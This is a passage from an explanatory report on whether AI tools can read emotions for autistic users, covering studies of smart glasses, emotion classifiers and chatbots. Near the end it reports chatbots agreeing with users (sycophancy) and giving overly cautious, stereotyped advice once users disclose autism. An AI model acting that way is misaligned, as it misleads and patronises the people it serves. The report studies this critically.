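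The acted conversations look much easier, but developers should be suspicious of that. Actors try to make an emotion audible. These actors also rated themselves while watching the same recording as the observers, so to some extent they were judging themselves as observers would. Each of their ratings covered a few seconds of speech, whereas people in the natural monologues gave one rating for two minutes. A company that tested only on the acted conversations would measure .53 for activation and might never discover that the figure for the natural monologues is .03.

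Training on acted speech can make a model worse at judging emotion in natural speech. Extra training on the actors' self-ratings lowered the audio model's agreement with natural speakers about valence from .26 to .04. The same training raised one text model's agreement about activation to .13, which was the best result for activation in the natural monologues but still very weak.

### When the subject matters to the speaker

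The study's most encouraging result is that gpt-oss-20B predicted valence much better when the speech mattered more to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had the model score this *personal significance* from 1 to 5, considering, for instance, whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical, and something personal or external. For natural speech, the CCC between the model's valence predictions and the speakers' ratings was .8 at level five, .49 at level four, and close to zero at levels one and two. For acted conversations, it was .7 at level five, .65 at level four, and about .25 at the bottom of the scale.

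It makes sense that someone talking about their own divorce reveals more than someone discussing a news story, but I would not build a product on the .8 figure yet. The significance scores are a language model's estimates, and the researchers checked only a random tenth of them for obvious errors. The same model also made the predictions, so it may have partly selected speech that was easy for it to predict from.

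Another problem is that the CCC tends to rise when the true ratings are more spread out, even if the typical error stays the same size, and significant events are often either very good or very bad. El-Tawil and colleagues report almost no correlation between significance and valence in the natural monologues (.01), but this doesn't rule the problem out, because a mixture of very good and very bad events would also produce a correlation near zero.

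If the result holds up, a tool could reasonably be more confident about a friend's long message on losing a job than about a remark on the weather. The result would help the employee less, because the employee doesn't know whether the disputed task matters to the manager.

### What readers get from a written post

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test for text in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States and asked each person to mark every emotion their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three matched the post's author in age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 or 2024 also labelled the posts: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers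 took a majority vote within each group.

They scored the labels with *F1*, which combines precision and recall. Suppose 20 authors mark their posts as annoyed, and a model labels 25 posts "annoyed", including 10 of those 20. The model's *precision*, the share of its "annoyed" labels that are right, is 10 out of 25, or .40. Its *recall*, the share of annoyed posts that it finds, is 10 out of 20, or .50. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or .44 here. *Macro* F1 is the average F1 over all the emotions, so a rare one like grief counts as much as joy.

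| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro F1, 28 categories | Macro F1, seven broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models | .38 | .50 | .40 | .54 |
| People similar to the author | .38 | .29 | .32 | .47 |
| People dissimilar to the author | .36 | .24 | .28 | .45 |

The models read emotions more accurately than both groups of human strangers, so an employee may well get a better reading of a message from a chatbot than from a stranger. The models were still often wrong. Merging similar emotions into seven broad categories raised every score, but not by enough for confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, to explain the errors.

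Precision matters most to someone who has just received an answer, and the models had no advantage there. Averaged over the emotions, about 38 percent of their labels matched the author's, the same as for people similar to the author. The models had higher recall, meaning they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. But by majority vote they labeled only 0.1 percent of posts neutral, while the authors labeled 6 percent neutral. Reading emotion into neutral posts is a worrying tendency in a tool for anxious people who want to know whether a short message means trouble. Asking a second chatbot would not be much of a check, since the models agreed with each other more than the human readers did.

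The easy posts contained plain cues such as "happy" or "thank you". The hard ones had no such words, appeared without the conversation they belonged to, or seemed emotional to readers although the author had marked them "neutral". One author introduced a pet dove in a few cheerful words and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. The manager's five words contain no emotion word either. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race improved their labels only slightly. A user can tell a chatbot what led up to a message, which ought to help more.

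These scores may still overstate how well readers can tell what a writer felt. Li and colleagues asked writers what their post expressed, not what they had felt, and Bagdon and colleagues showed that those can differ. On the other hand, some of the disagreement may come from writers mislabeling their own posts. The researchers judged that about 9 percent of posts had labels that the content couldn't justify, perhaps because some participants clicked through carelessly.

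### Emotions in a conversation

A conversation gives readers more context than a single post, but it doesn't remove the gap. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers in written chats with what they thought was a chatbot. A hidden human operator wrote the replies, with instructions to leave them pleased, neutral or displeased. Each participant later labelled their own emotions in their first chat, and three outside annotators labelled the same 838 messages.

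The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was .61 among the annotators but averaged .21 between annotators and customers. When the customer or an annotator labelled a message as angry, both did so in about 23 percent of cases. For annoyance, the share was 15 percent. Annotators often saw gratitude that the customers didn't report, probably because people type "thank you" out of politeness. Annotators also sometimes saw gratitude where the customer reported relief.

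Nobody in the experiment had really lost a suitcase, and some participants may have typed angry words without feeling angry, which could make agreement lower than it would be with real customers. Still, the pattern is a reason to be cautious about validating a tool by showing that several annotators agree.

Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, ran four open language models, the newest from 2025, on the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They gave the models every earlier turn of a conversation and asked for the emotion in the next line. The best macro F1 was .52 on one collection of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, .31 on another from the same series, and .41 on a collection of everyday conversations. Fear and disgust were especially hard. In the everyday conversations, the models failed on almost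 half the lines that contained a negation or an exclamation mark.

Four people then relabelled 200 lines from each of four collections. Including the original label, each line had five labels, and at least four of them matched in only 35 percent of cases. Many of those lines were neutral. Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many of the models' apparent errors are reasonable readings of ambiguous lines. When they accepted any emotion that at least one person had chosen, eight models scored between 70 and 97 percent. This rule is very generous, because several of the six or seven possible answers count as correct when people disagree about a line. Still, the scores show that a model's reading is usually one that some person would share.

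These tests are designed to measure perceived emotion. They can't show much about what a speaker felt, and sitcom characters have no real feelings to compare it with. For a tool that stays at level two ("many people would read this as annoyed"), disagreement among readers is itself useful. Ambiguous lines in the harder *Friends* collection tended to have an unclear purpose or several purposes at once, no emotion word, and little helpful context. A simple classifier using hand-coded features like these predicted whether agreement would be low, medium or high with 58 to 84 percent accuracy, depending on the collection. A developer could try to build a similar classifier into a tool to warn users when readers are likely to disagree.

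The researchers also had models judge whether each emotion was plausible for a given line, taking one emotion at a time. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, both from 2026, agreed with the human labels about as well as an older LLaMA model did.

### Irony and remarks that come out wrong

Much of what puzzles people in messages is irony, tact or an unintended insult, which emotion labels barely capture. Psychologists use short stories to test how well people understand these. In one, Helen's husband invites Sarah to a surprise party for Helen, and Sarah then mentions the party in front of Helen. Readers have to spot the *faux pas*, explain why it was awkward, and say whether Sarah remembered that the party was a secret. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on such stories in November 2023, in English and German,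 and compared their answers with published human scores.

GPT-4 earned 92 percent of the points on the faux pas stories, compared with 95 percent for non-autistic adults. When it had to find the upsetting remark in a dialogue, it scored 63 percent in English and 67 percent in German. Non-autistic men had scored 60 percent, non-autistic women 70 percent, and men with an Asperger's diagnosis 50 percent. GPT-3.5 did clearly worse on both tests.

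GPT-4's performance on irony was erratic. In one story with an ironic remark, it got every point in German but only about half of them in English. A bilingual person who understood the irony in one language would be unlikely to miss it in the other. In earlier research that Holl-Etten and colleagues review, GPT-4 scored 100 percent at explaining characters' behaviour in a set of stories, but 65 percent at naming characters' emotions.

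These stories are easier than the employee's problem of interpreting the manager's message, because a narrator has already said what each person knows and wants, and the scoring manual has an agreed answer. The stories have also been in print for years, so the models may have been trained on them, although this is less of a concern with the German versions.

The models in this test are three years old. The leading chatbots of late 2026 are far more capable and may well handle irony and faux pas better than GPT-4 did. A more capable model could also make better use of the background the employee supplies, but it would still have to guess at what the manager left out.

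Researchers also disagree about whether a cautious answer is a wrong one. In a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 scored about 60 percent on a children's version of the faux pas test, where humans scored around 90. It often recognised that a remark could offend but gave no definite answer on whether the speaker knew. Strachan's team marked uncertain answers as wrong, though accepting them raised the scores only a little. Holl-Etten and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to choose the most likely answer and scored its hedges separately. It still used words such as "maybe" in up to 42 percent of its answers to the faux pas questions. Holl-Etten's team regards this as a drawback for autistic users, who they say benefit most from clear responses.

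Hedging is a fault only when the evidence is strong enough to support a definite answer. In the party story, the plot shows that Sarah forgot, so hedging is unhelpful, but the evidence in "Fine. Do it your way." is weaker, and a "maybe" is accurate. To find out whether GPT-4 hedged in the right places, researchers would have to check whether its hedged answers were wrong more often than the others.

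## Glasses and apps that name emotions: results with autistic users

A tool that often misreads faces could still help its user, for instance by getting a child to look at faces more. Researchers have looked for such benefits mainly in autistic children wearing smart glasses. The best-known of these glasses is Superpower Glass, a Stanford prototype that shows the child an emoticon for the expression of the person in view.

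### How Superpower Glass worked

*Superpower Glass* (Voss, Washington and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which a camera on the glasses sends 30 small greyscale frames a second to an Android phone, where software searches them for a face. Once it finds one, the glasses send a sharper, cropped image of the face. The software compares this image with a stored estimate of the person's neutral expression, a step called "neutral subtraction", and sorts the difference into an emotion category. The phone sends the category back to the glasses, which display a word, a colour or an emoticon and can also speak the emotion's name.

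Neutral subtraction is a sensible way to handle eyebrows that always look angry. *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids “See” Emotions*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the developers, gives the example of a grandfather with a permanently furrowed brow. The developers say they cared little about average accuracy because software that is 98 percent accurate may consistently fail on a handful of people. If two of those people are a child's parents, the glasses are useless to that child.

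The software filtered the classifier's results to avoid false positives and rapid switching between emotions. A reading that barely passed the filter looked the same to the child as one that passed easily, and in their descriptions of the software, the developers never mention showing the child how confident it was.

A blank display was ambiguous too. In early trials, poor lighting sometimes stopped the software from finding a face, and the child couldn't distinguish this from a neutral expression. The team added a signal, later a green box, that lit up whenever the software detected a face. But the system had no symbol for "can't tell", so a green box with no emoticon could still mean either a neutral expression or a reading that the filter had removed.

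Descriptions of the glasses also differ on whether the emoticon represents a facial expression or a feeling. In the developers' article, an angry emoticon means "You found an angry face", but NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, said the app would "identify the emotion of the person in view".

In the home pilot by Daniels and colleagues, 10 of 14 children reported errors in emotion recognition, and 6 of 14 parents said they made their expressions more emotive because of the software's limited accuracy. Those parents' children were therefore practising on exaggerated faces, which are easier to recognise than everyday expressions.

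### The randomised trial

*A Wearable Social Interaction Aid for Children with Autism* (Haber, Voss and colleagues, 2020) calls the glasses "a learning tool, not a prosthesis". The researchers expected children to learn to recognise expressions and then stop wearing the device. The Stanford team's randomised trial therefore measured whether children's skills improved, not whether the live labels were correct or useful during a conversation.

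Between 2016 and 2018, the team enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving applied behaviour analysis, a common therapy. It randomly assigned 40 of them to use the glasses as well, and the other 31 continued with therapy alone. Families in the glasses group were supposed to hold four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks.

In the results, published in 2019, children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others on the socialisation part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, which the researchers scored from parents' reports. The p-value was .005, below the strict threshold of .0125 the team had set because it was testing four main outcomes. The other three outcomes also favoured the glasses, but none met the threshold.

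Furfaro (2019) pointed out in *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* that two of those three were tests of emotion recognition. Furfaro also reported that the Vineland gain was gone six weeks after treatment ended. Nineteen children dropped out before the end of treatment and another 16 before the end of the follow-up, so the trial lost almost half of its participants. Children given the glasses used them for only about half the recommended time. Parents knew which group their child was in, and Rebecca Jones of Weill Cornell Medicine told Furfaro that simply seeing a child in the glasses could have changed how parents perceived the child's behaviour.

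A trial this small, with so many dropouts, could easily have missed a modest improvement in emotion recognition. But it gives no good reason to believe there was one, and the developers overstated the evidence when they wrote in 2020 that the glasses improve children's recognition of emotions. Results were more promising in their earlier pilot, where eleven children's average score on an emotion-guessing game rose from 28 correct answers to 38. But the pilot had no control group, so it couldn't show how much the children would have improved without the glasses.

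It is a serious problem that the Vineland gain faded, because the glasses were meant to be a learning tool. Unlike a hearing aid, a learning tool has to produce benefits that last after the person stops using it.

A study of rival glasses gives another reason to be careful with parents' reports. *Social Communication Coaching Smartglasses* (Keshav, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017) tested whether 21 autistic children and young adults would tolerate glasses made by Brain Power, where several of the researchers worked. Nineteen wore them for a whole session of an hour or more. The other two, both five-year-olds, wouldn't keep them on for even a minute, yet all 21 tolerated the experience according to their caregivers' ratings. The study didn't test whether the glasses helped anyone.

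### What became of the glasses

The developers wrote that they were confident Superpower Glass worked but didn't know why. The emotion labels might have helped, or the green box might have drawn children's attention to faces, or families might have benefited from interacting more. Stanford began a second trial to find out. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* describes two versions of the software, one aimed at getting children to engage with faces and the other at emotion recognition. Children aged 4 to 8 were to use the software for four weeks. The registry lists the trial as "terminated", with 20 participants. A company selling emotion labels therefore can't cite Superpower Glass as proof that the labels help.

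Stanford had licensed the technology exclusively to Cognoa, a company founded by team member Dennis Wall. In February 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the technology "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but isn't an approval. Cognoa planned to offer the glasses as a prescription therapy but doesn't appear to have released them. Google stopped selling the hardware in March 2023 and ended support that September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023). In a January press release, Cognoa (2026) promoted a different product, Canvas Dx, which helps evaluate young children for autism.

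Phone apps have even less evidence behind them. *Mobile Application to identify and recognize emotions for children with autism* (Al-Saadi and Al-Thani, 2023) reviewed studies of apps meant to help autistic children identify and express emotions. Only six of the 659 articles it found met its criteria. Three of the six had three participants each, the largest had 19, and only one was a randomised trial. The reported results were mostly positive, but studies this small can't show whether an app works.

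### Is recognising expressions the right target?

Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Furfaro that most autistic children can recognise emotions. Kasari thinks they have trouble relating the emotion to its context and knowing what to do about it. The employee could have the same problem. Even if the glasses correctly label the manager's expression as annoyed, the employee still has to work out whether "Do it your way" is permission.

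Researchers don't agree on whether autistic people are worse at recognising emotions. Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026), in *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, call the literature "famously mixed". Some studies find a difference between autistic and non-autistic people, some find none, and some find one only for particular emotions, such as anger. One possible reason is *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is common among autistic people, but many don't have it. If alexithymia makes other people's emotions harder to recognise, as some researchers think, a study's result will depend partly on how many of its participants have it.

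Keating and colleagues gave emotion tasks to 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults to study how each group recognises expressions. Non-autistic people who distinguished more clearly between their own emotions were better at recognising other people's, while among autistic people, those who understood the meanings of emotion words more precisely were better at it. These are correlations, so they don't show that explaining the words would improve anyone's recognition. But they suggest that a one-word label such as "contempt" may be more useful to some autistic users than to others, and a developer could easily test whether adding a short definition helps.

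Reed, Bastiani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults*, are more convinced that autistic people have a general difficulty recognising emotions, and they tried to reduce it through practice. Their participants were 184 adults who identified as autistic, fewer than 40% of whom reported a formal diagnosis. In each of four online sessions, half of them saw computer-generated faces for a second each and chose one of six emotions, trying again until they were right. The control group did the same exercise with coloured rectangles.

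The test was harder than the training. It used 48 images of a man's face, some with very faint expressions, and each appeared for only 150 milliseconds.

| Test | Correct answers, trained on faces | Correct answers, trained on colours |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67% | 67% |
| After four sessions, same face | 81% | 69% |
| After four sessions, new face | 78% | 72% |
| Two weeks later, same face | 79% | 71% |

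The training clearly worked on the face people had practised with, where their advantage over the control group was 12 percentage points. On a new face, a woman's, the advantage was 6 points. Reed and colleagues tested only one new face, so it is hard to predict how much of the improvement would carry over to the employee's manager.

The study found little evidence of a benefit in daily life. Scores on a social-skills questionnaire didn't differ meaningfully between the groups, either straight after training or two weeks later. At two weeks, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the study had improved their ability to recognise emotions. The average was 47 in the group trained on faces and 33 in the control group. The trained group also reported a somewhat larger increase in social interactions, 38 against 28. But the control group had spent four sessions naming colours and had little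 reason to think they were getting better at reading faces, so expectations could explain some of the difference.

The training also left out uncertainty. Participants couldn't answer "neutral" or "can't tell", and every face had one correct answer because the researchers had generated it to show a particular emotion. This kind of practice may make people quicker to name an emotion when they should hold back.

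### Prompts in the middle of a conversation

Even an accurate emotion label may come at a bad time. In *There is just too much going on there*, Radford, Reidinger and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 threads about nonverbal communication on Wrong Planet, an online forum where autistic adults discuss their experiences. They reviewed 362 first-hand accounts, according to Drexel University's summary of the study, *‘Too Much Going On’*. The writers said they needed extra time and effort to process nonverbal signals, so they didn't always register a smile or a change of tone immediately. One described speaking while keeping track of eye contact and gestures as "just too much going on". Another found nonverbal cues too easy to misinterpret and wished people would just say what they meant.

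People who join a thread about nonverbal communication may struggle with it more than most autistic adults do, so these accounts can't show how common the problem is. They still suggest a risk with live prompts. An employee who is already listening, planning a reply and watching the manager's face would also have to read a display. The display saves effort only if the employee trusts it enough to stop watching the face, and current software isn't reliable enough to justify that. Adding a confidence level would give the employee even more to process.

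The Stanford team had the same worry about children, but its results at home were reassuring. Voss and colleagues report that sound and pictures together didn't distract the children too much, and in the pilot by Daniels and colleagues, 12 of 14 children preferred having both. But a child playing a game with a parent can stop to think about an emoji, which is much harder in a meeting. The children in Voss and colleagues' study also steadily lost interest in the glasses.

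For adults who need more time, help after the conversation may work better, such as a recording they can replay or a transcript they can discuss with a chatbot. Drexel University also advises the other people in the conversation to put feelings into words and ask questions instead of assuming. If a manager says "I'm happy with that, go ahead", the glasses have much less to interpret.

### The Expressiveness Mirror

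Microsoft researchers built a tool that did show how likely each reading was, although it interpreted the user's own face. *Lessons Learned in Designing AI for Autistic Adults* (Begel, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Expressiveness Mirror, a video-calling prototype meant to show autistic adults how a non-autistic person would probably interpret their expressions. It displayed an emoji for each of the six basic emotions, and each emoji became larger and more strongly coloured as the software's estimate of that expression's likelihood rose. Emojis dimmed below 20 percent, and no more than two could light up at once.

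The idea was popular at first. The team showed five autistic adults recorded conversations between actors, with a designer choosing the symbols by hand, and one of them responded, "1000% I want this." The researchers then recruited 21 autistic participants for a two-week study of the working version, but cancelled the second week because the first seven sessions went so badly. One participant complained that "happy" was lighting up all the time, and others were confused when "happy" and "sad" lit up together. The designer hadn't made such mistakes, so the first group had been enthusiastic about a much better tool than the one Microsoft could build.

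Users also thought the Mirror's row of emoji showed their true emotions, when it was meant to show perceived emotion. They then either tried to work out why it was wrong or doubted their own understanding of how they felt, even though they had direct access to their own feelings. The employee has no such access to the manager's feelings and would find a wrong label even harder to dismiss.

The way the Mirror showed likelihood may have added to the confusion. Two lit emoji could mean that the software couldn't distinguish between happy and sad, or that the person was both at once. A bigger emoji could mean "more likely to be happy" or "happier". Begel and colleagues compared calls with and without the Mirror but never varied how it showed likelihood, so we can't tell from their study whether the changing sizes helped or did harm.

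Most participants could already interpret these six emotions. They wanted help with stress, anxiety, frustration, confusion and sarcasm, which are more useful to recognize at work but probably harder to detect from a face. Despite their complaints, they asked the team for a version that would interpret the other person's expressions. They had only heard that version described, and people had also liked the Mirror before they tried it.

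### No trial has tested how to show uncertainty

None of these studies varied how a tool conveyed uncertainty. The Superpower Glass trial compared glasses with no glasses, and the follow-up that Stanford terminated compared two kinds of feedback. No other trial of an emotion-naming tool with autistic users appears to have tested this. Developers therefore have no direct evidence on whether "looks angry, but I'm not sure" leads an autistic user to better decisions than "angry" does, or whether the hedge just makes the conversation more tiring. This is the most important missing experiment because the tools' readings are so often wrong.

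*Smart Glasses*, from the University of Cambridge's Autism Research Centre, describes a project to find out whether machine learning can recognise people's thoughts and feelings in real time and give useful feedback during conversations. The researchers will first test existing algorithms on recordings of actors, which will probably make the software seem more accurate than it would in ordinary conversation. They are also working with Emteq Labs, whose glasses detect signals linked to facial expressions, and consulting autistic people about the design.

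The centre expects to share results in October 2028. Its plan doesn't mention comparing ways to show uncertainty. One of its aims is to develop models that can identify thoughts and feelings "even when the data are unclear", but in those cases a model often shouldn't name any emotion. The project would be more useful if it also tested how autistic users respond when a model names none.

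## Chatbots that explain other people: what autistic users report

Unlike smart glasses, a chatbot can be used after a conversation is over. Autistic people already use chatbots to interpret messages like the manager's. Those who have told researchers about it are mostly pleased with the answers, but it is harder to find out whether the answers are right.

### A chatbot against a disguised human

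Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, asked 11 autistic people to bring their own questions about communication at work to two chatbots, Paprika and Pepper. Paprika ran on GPT-4. Pepper was a graduate student typing replies, though the participants believed both were software. Each participant had two sessions of up to ten minutes with each chatbot and rated it on scales from 1 to 7 after every session.

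| Average rating | GPT-4 | Disguised human |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| How well it understood the user | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Would use it in future | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4. Its speed and longer answers don't seem to explain this. For the last five, the researchers slowed GPT-4 to the student's pace and kept its replies about as long as the student's, and its lead grew on all four ratings.

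Nine participants liked the way GPT-4 laid out its answers, often as numbered or bulleted lists. Others mentioned privacy or the polite, earnest tone. Jang and colleagues point out that many of these qualities have little to do with whether the social advice is good.

The student often asked a follow-up question before giving advice, while GPT-4 tended to assume the missing background and answer at once. Seven participants found the extra questions off-putting. Four had less confidence in GPT-4's advice because of its assumptions, and two of these four also found the student's questions off-putting. So even people who distrust advice based on assumptions may not want to supply the missing facts. A company that tuned its chatbot to please these participants might well remove follow-up questions, even though asking "Does your manager always write like this?" would probably improve a reading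 of the manager's message more than any amount of analysis of its five words.

The researchers also showed the transcripts to a counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students. She found much of GPT-4's advice similar to her own, and called its suggestion to keep written records of a conflict with a supervisor "perfect". Other answers worried her. GPT-4 advised one participant to be approachable, which doesn't tell an autistic person what to do. It also tended to assume that difficult conversations would go well, which would leave a user unprepared if a supervisor refused a request.

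The counsellor had no such reservations about the student's answers, which the participants had liked less. But she was only one expert, and the student had consulted her about good practice before the study. Participants could reply that a job coach is there to help people fit in at work, which may not be what they want from a chatbot. That is a fair answer to some of her criticisms, but not to the one about optimism, because a supervisor may refuse a request whatever the user's goals are.

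The study's title comes from a participant who said a chatbot would probably be "the only thing I can trust", because not every company is inclusive. This trust reflects conditions at work as much as the quality of GPT-4. Five participants felt they had nobody to ask for help with communication at work, and one of them had stopped asking her husband because his reactions were hurtful. All 11 had trouble getting clear instructions and had met with disapproval when they asked for more detail. Even a chatbot that isn't very accurate can be more appealing than asking people who react this way.

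### Decoding messages and suspecting manipulation

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* draws on far more people, analysing 3,984 posts about ChatGPT by self-identified autistic users of Reddit, X and Tumblr from January 2023 to September 2025. Some users decoded confusing messages with it. They also liked that they could ask the same thing repeatedly without wearing out their friends, and that they didn't have to *mask*, or hide autistic traits to fit in.

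One user turned to ChatGPT for help to "distinguish reality from distortion" when facing "subtle gaslighting". Identifying gaslighting is much harder than judging whether a message sounds annoyed. Gaslighting means deliberately making someone doubt their own memory or judgement, so a chatbot that confirms the suspicion makes a claim about motive (level four) and often about character (level five). Its only evidence is the account of someone who already suspects manipulation. A second opinion could be extremely valuable to a person who is right but keeps hearing that they have misunderstood, but a confident "yes" could end a friendship if the suspicion is wrong.

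Another user, warning about the use of ChatGPT to diagnose autism, said it "is coded to agree with you". The warning applies at least as well to a quarrel, where the user supplies all the facts. Researchers have tested in experiments how readily models agree with the user. Someone else came to depend on ChatGPT so much that they couldn't send an email without it, and called this "the ultimate masking".

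The posts show the range of uses but not how common each one is. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, and people who tried ChatGPT once and forgot about it rarely write such posts. The analysis produced 239 codes for benefits and 50 for risks, but each code represents a kind of experience, so these numbers don't show that most users benefit.

Some developers have built chatbots for this purpose. Michael Daniel, an Australian data analyst who is autistic and has ADHD, made Autistic Translator with OpenAI's models after losing a job. The user describes a confusing situation, and the tool explains what was left unspoken. Daniel later turned it into an app called NeuroTranslator, partly because he wanted to communicate better with his non-autistic wife, according to KSL's *How AI is transforming the lives of neurodivergent people*.

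A Washington Post story carried by Stars and Stripes describes three people who tried Autistic Translator. Eva Dale's grandmother kept mentioning that her dog needed to go out. Dale took this literally until her mother explained that her grandmother was asking her to walk the dog. Dale was sceptical of the tool, so she typed in the same situation and got the same explanation as her mother's.

Theron Pierce asked an AI tool why an after-school programme had laid them off from a job teaching cello. The tool answered that Pierce's supervisors had taken their persistent questions and requests for feedback as incompetence. Pierce found this "eye-opening", and easier to process because it came without human emotion. The explanation may be true. Participants in the study by Jang and colleagues also felt that asking for detail made them look as if they didn't know what they were doing. That makes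 the explanation worth considering, but it isn't evidence of what Pierce's supervisors thought, and the tool had no information from them. Programmes also lay people off because money runs out. If the explanation is wrong and leads Pierce to ask fewer questions in their next job, it could hurt them there.

The third user, Phillip Lee, got a useful reply on why people get angry when he doesn't smile. When he asked more specific questions about his own life, the answers became vague, and sometimes he got no answer. Lee now prefers to ask colleagues and family.

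The tool did well on questions about convention, such as what "the dog has to go out" usually means. The answer is common knowledge, and Dale's mother could confirm it. A tool can answer such questions bluntly, but to explain why particular supervisors laid off a particular teacher, it needs information that the user may not have. Lawrence Fung, a psychiatrist at Stanford, similarly warned the newspaper that autistic people don't always get the whole picture and that the tool relies on their understanding of the situation. The vague answers Lee got were probably more accurate than a confident story would have been, but they didn't help him, while his colleagues could tell him what they actually thought.

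### What changes when the user mentions autism

According to research reviewed in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026), neurodivergent users often find a chatbot's default answers too neurotypical, so they write instructions that describe their preferences and diagnosis. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how mentioning autism affects a chatbot's advice.

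The researchers started from 12 stereotypes, such as the idea that autistic people are introverted or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they had language models write 120 everyday dilemmas with two options, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest. Six models then answered each dilemma ten times with a sentence disclosing autism and ten times without one. In further runs, the user claimed to have the stereotyped trait or its opposite. In all, the study produced 345,000 answers.

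Advice about social invitations changed the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining them 74.4 percent of the time when the user disclosed autism, and 15.5 percent otherwise. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely on average. Most of the models also recommended familiar choices more often and dating less often, with a weaker shift away from confronting people. Their advice hardly changed on dilemmas about intelligence or honesty. Disclosure made a statistically significant difference in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

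The researchers then showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about whether the extra caution was good. One was furious at advice not to ask someone out, while another thought it made sense. A third "really appreciated" the caution and didn't want a chatbot pushing them into burnout. A fourth objected, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some approved of the caution in one situation and found it patronising in another. Most said they would still disclose their autism when asking for advice.

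This shift in advice can be useful. Users mention autism because they want the model to take it into account, and someone who finds parties exhausting may be glad to be told they can stay at home. But users see only one answer, with no sign that the same model would usually have recommended the opposite if they hadn't mentioned autism.

A model's explanation can make bias harder to notice. When interviewees saw bar charts of the models' choices, many suspected bias or condescension. After reading a model's reasons, some changed their minds, including one who decided they had "jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality". Wohn and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations persuade people that the advice is reasonable. But a fluent argument for resting at home doesn't show whether the model based its advice on the user's tiredness or on the word "autistic". Petrova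 (2026), in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*, quotes Caleb Wohn, who is autistic, as saying that AI is "very good at seeming reliable".

One interviewee recommended asking the same question with and without disclosing autism and comparing the answers, which is sensible but doubles the work. Another preferred to describe relevant traits instead of naming autism. That wouldn't remove the effect on the advice, because stating a stereotyped trait changed it in 64 of the 72 combinations, more often than disclosing autism did. But the model would then be responding to traits the user had chosen to describe.

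The disclosure study used artificial dilemmas and forced the models to choose between two options. Most of the models were also small or old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias when GPT-4o-mini simulated groups of four characters, one of them autistic. The model portrayed the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating that character. This adds only a little support, since GPT-4o-mini was also one of the six models in the disclosure study.

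Neither study tested interpretation, so we don't know whether mentioning autism would change how a chatbot interprets the manager's message. The chatbot might interpret the message the same way but give different advice, such as letting the matter drop instead of asking the manager. A developer could check both by running a few hundred messages through the chatbot with and without the disclosure.

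### TwIPS and NeuroBridge

*TwIPS* (Haroon and Dogar, 2024) describes a texting app that uses GPT-4. Its Interpret feature describes the tone and meaning of an incoming message, and the user can click on an emoji or figure of speech to have it explained. Preview predicts how the recipient will react to an outgoing message, and Suggest offers a softer version if the message seems blunt.

Eight autistic people recruited at a university tried the app in a lab. They chatted with "Ben", who they knew wasn't real, first about a friend's birthday and then about a trip. In the second conversation, GPT-4 wrote Ben's messages, with instructions to include sarcasm, jokes and emoji. Participants agreed strongly that Interpret had understood the messages correctly, rating it 6.5 out of 7 on average. But GPT-4 was explaining jokes it had written itself, and Ben had no real feelings to check the explanations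 against. The score shows that the explanations made sense to the participants, but not how well the app would interpret a real manager.

Interpret described each message without showing a confidence level. One participant asked for a visual "certainty measure" because they worried that "I'm going to trust it when I shouldn't trust it". They thought it would be especially useful for slang and inside jokes, and would remind people to trust their own instincts too. Haroon and Dogar also recommend confidence indicators, or words such as "could" and "might", but they didn't test either.

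Two other participants suggested letting senders see how the app had interpreted their messages, so they could correct it. This is probably the best idea in the study, because only the sender knows what the message meant. At work, though, the manager would discover that the employee had run the message through software, and might politely deny being annoyed.

The features for outgoing messages sometimes treated a clear opinion as a problem. When one participant said they didn't want to organise a large group, Preview warned that Ben might find this dismissive. The participant replied that this was what they meant to convey. Suggest also turned a doubtful question about inviting other people into a neutral one, which removed the participant's preference for a small party.

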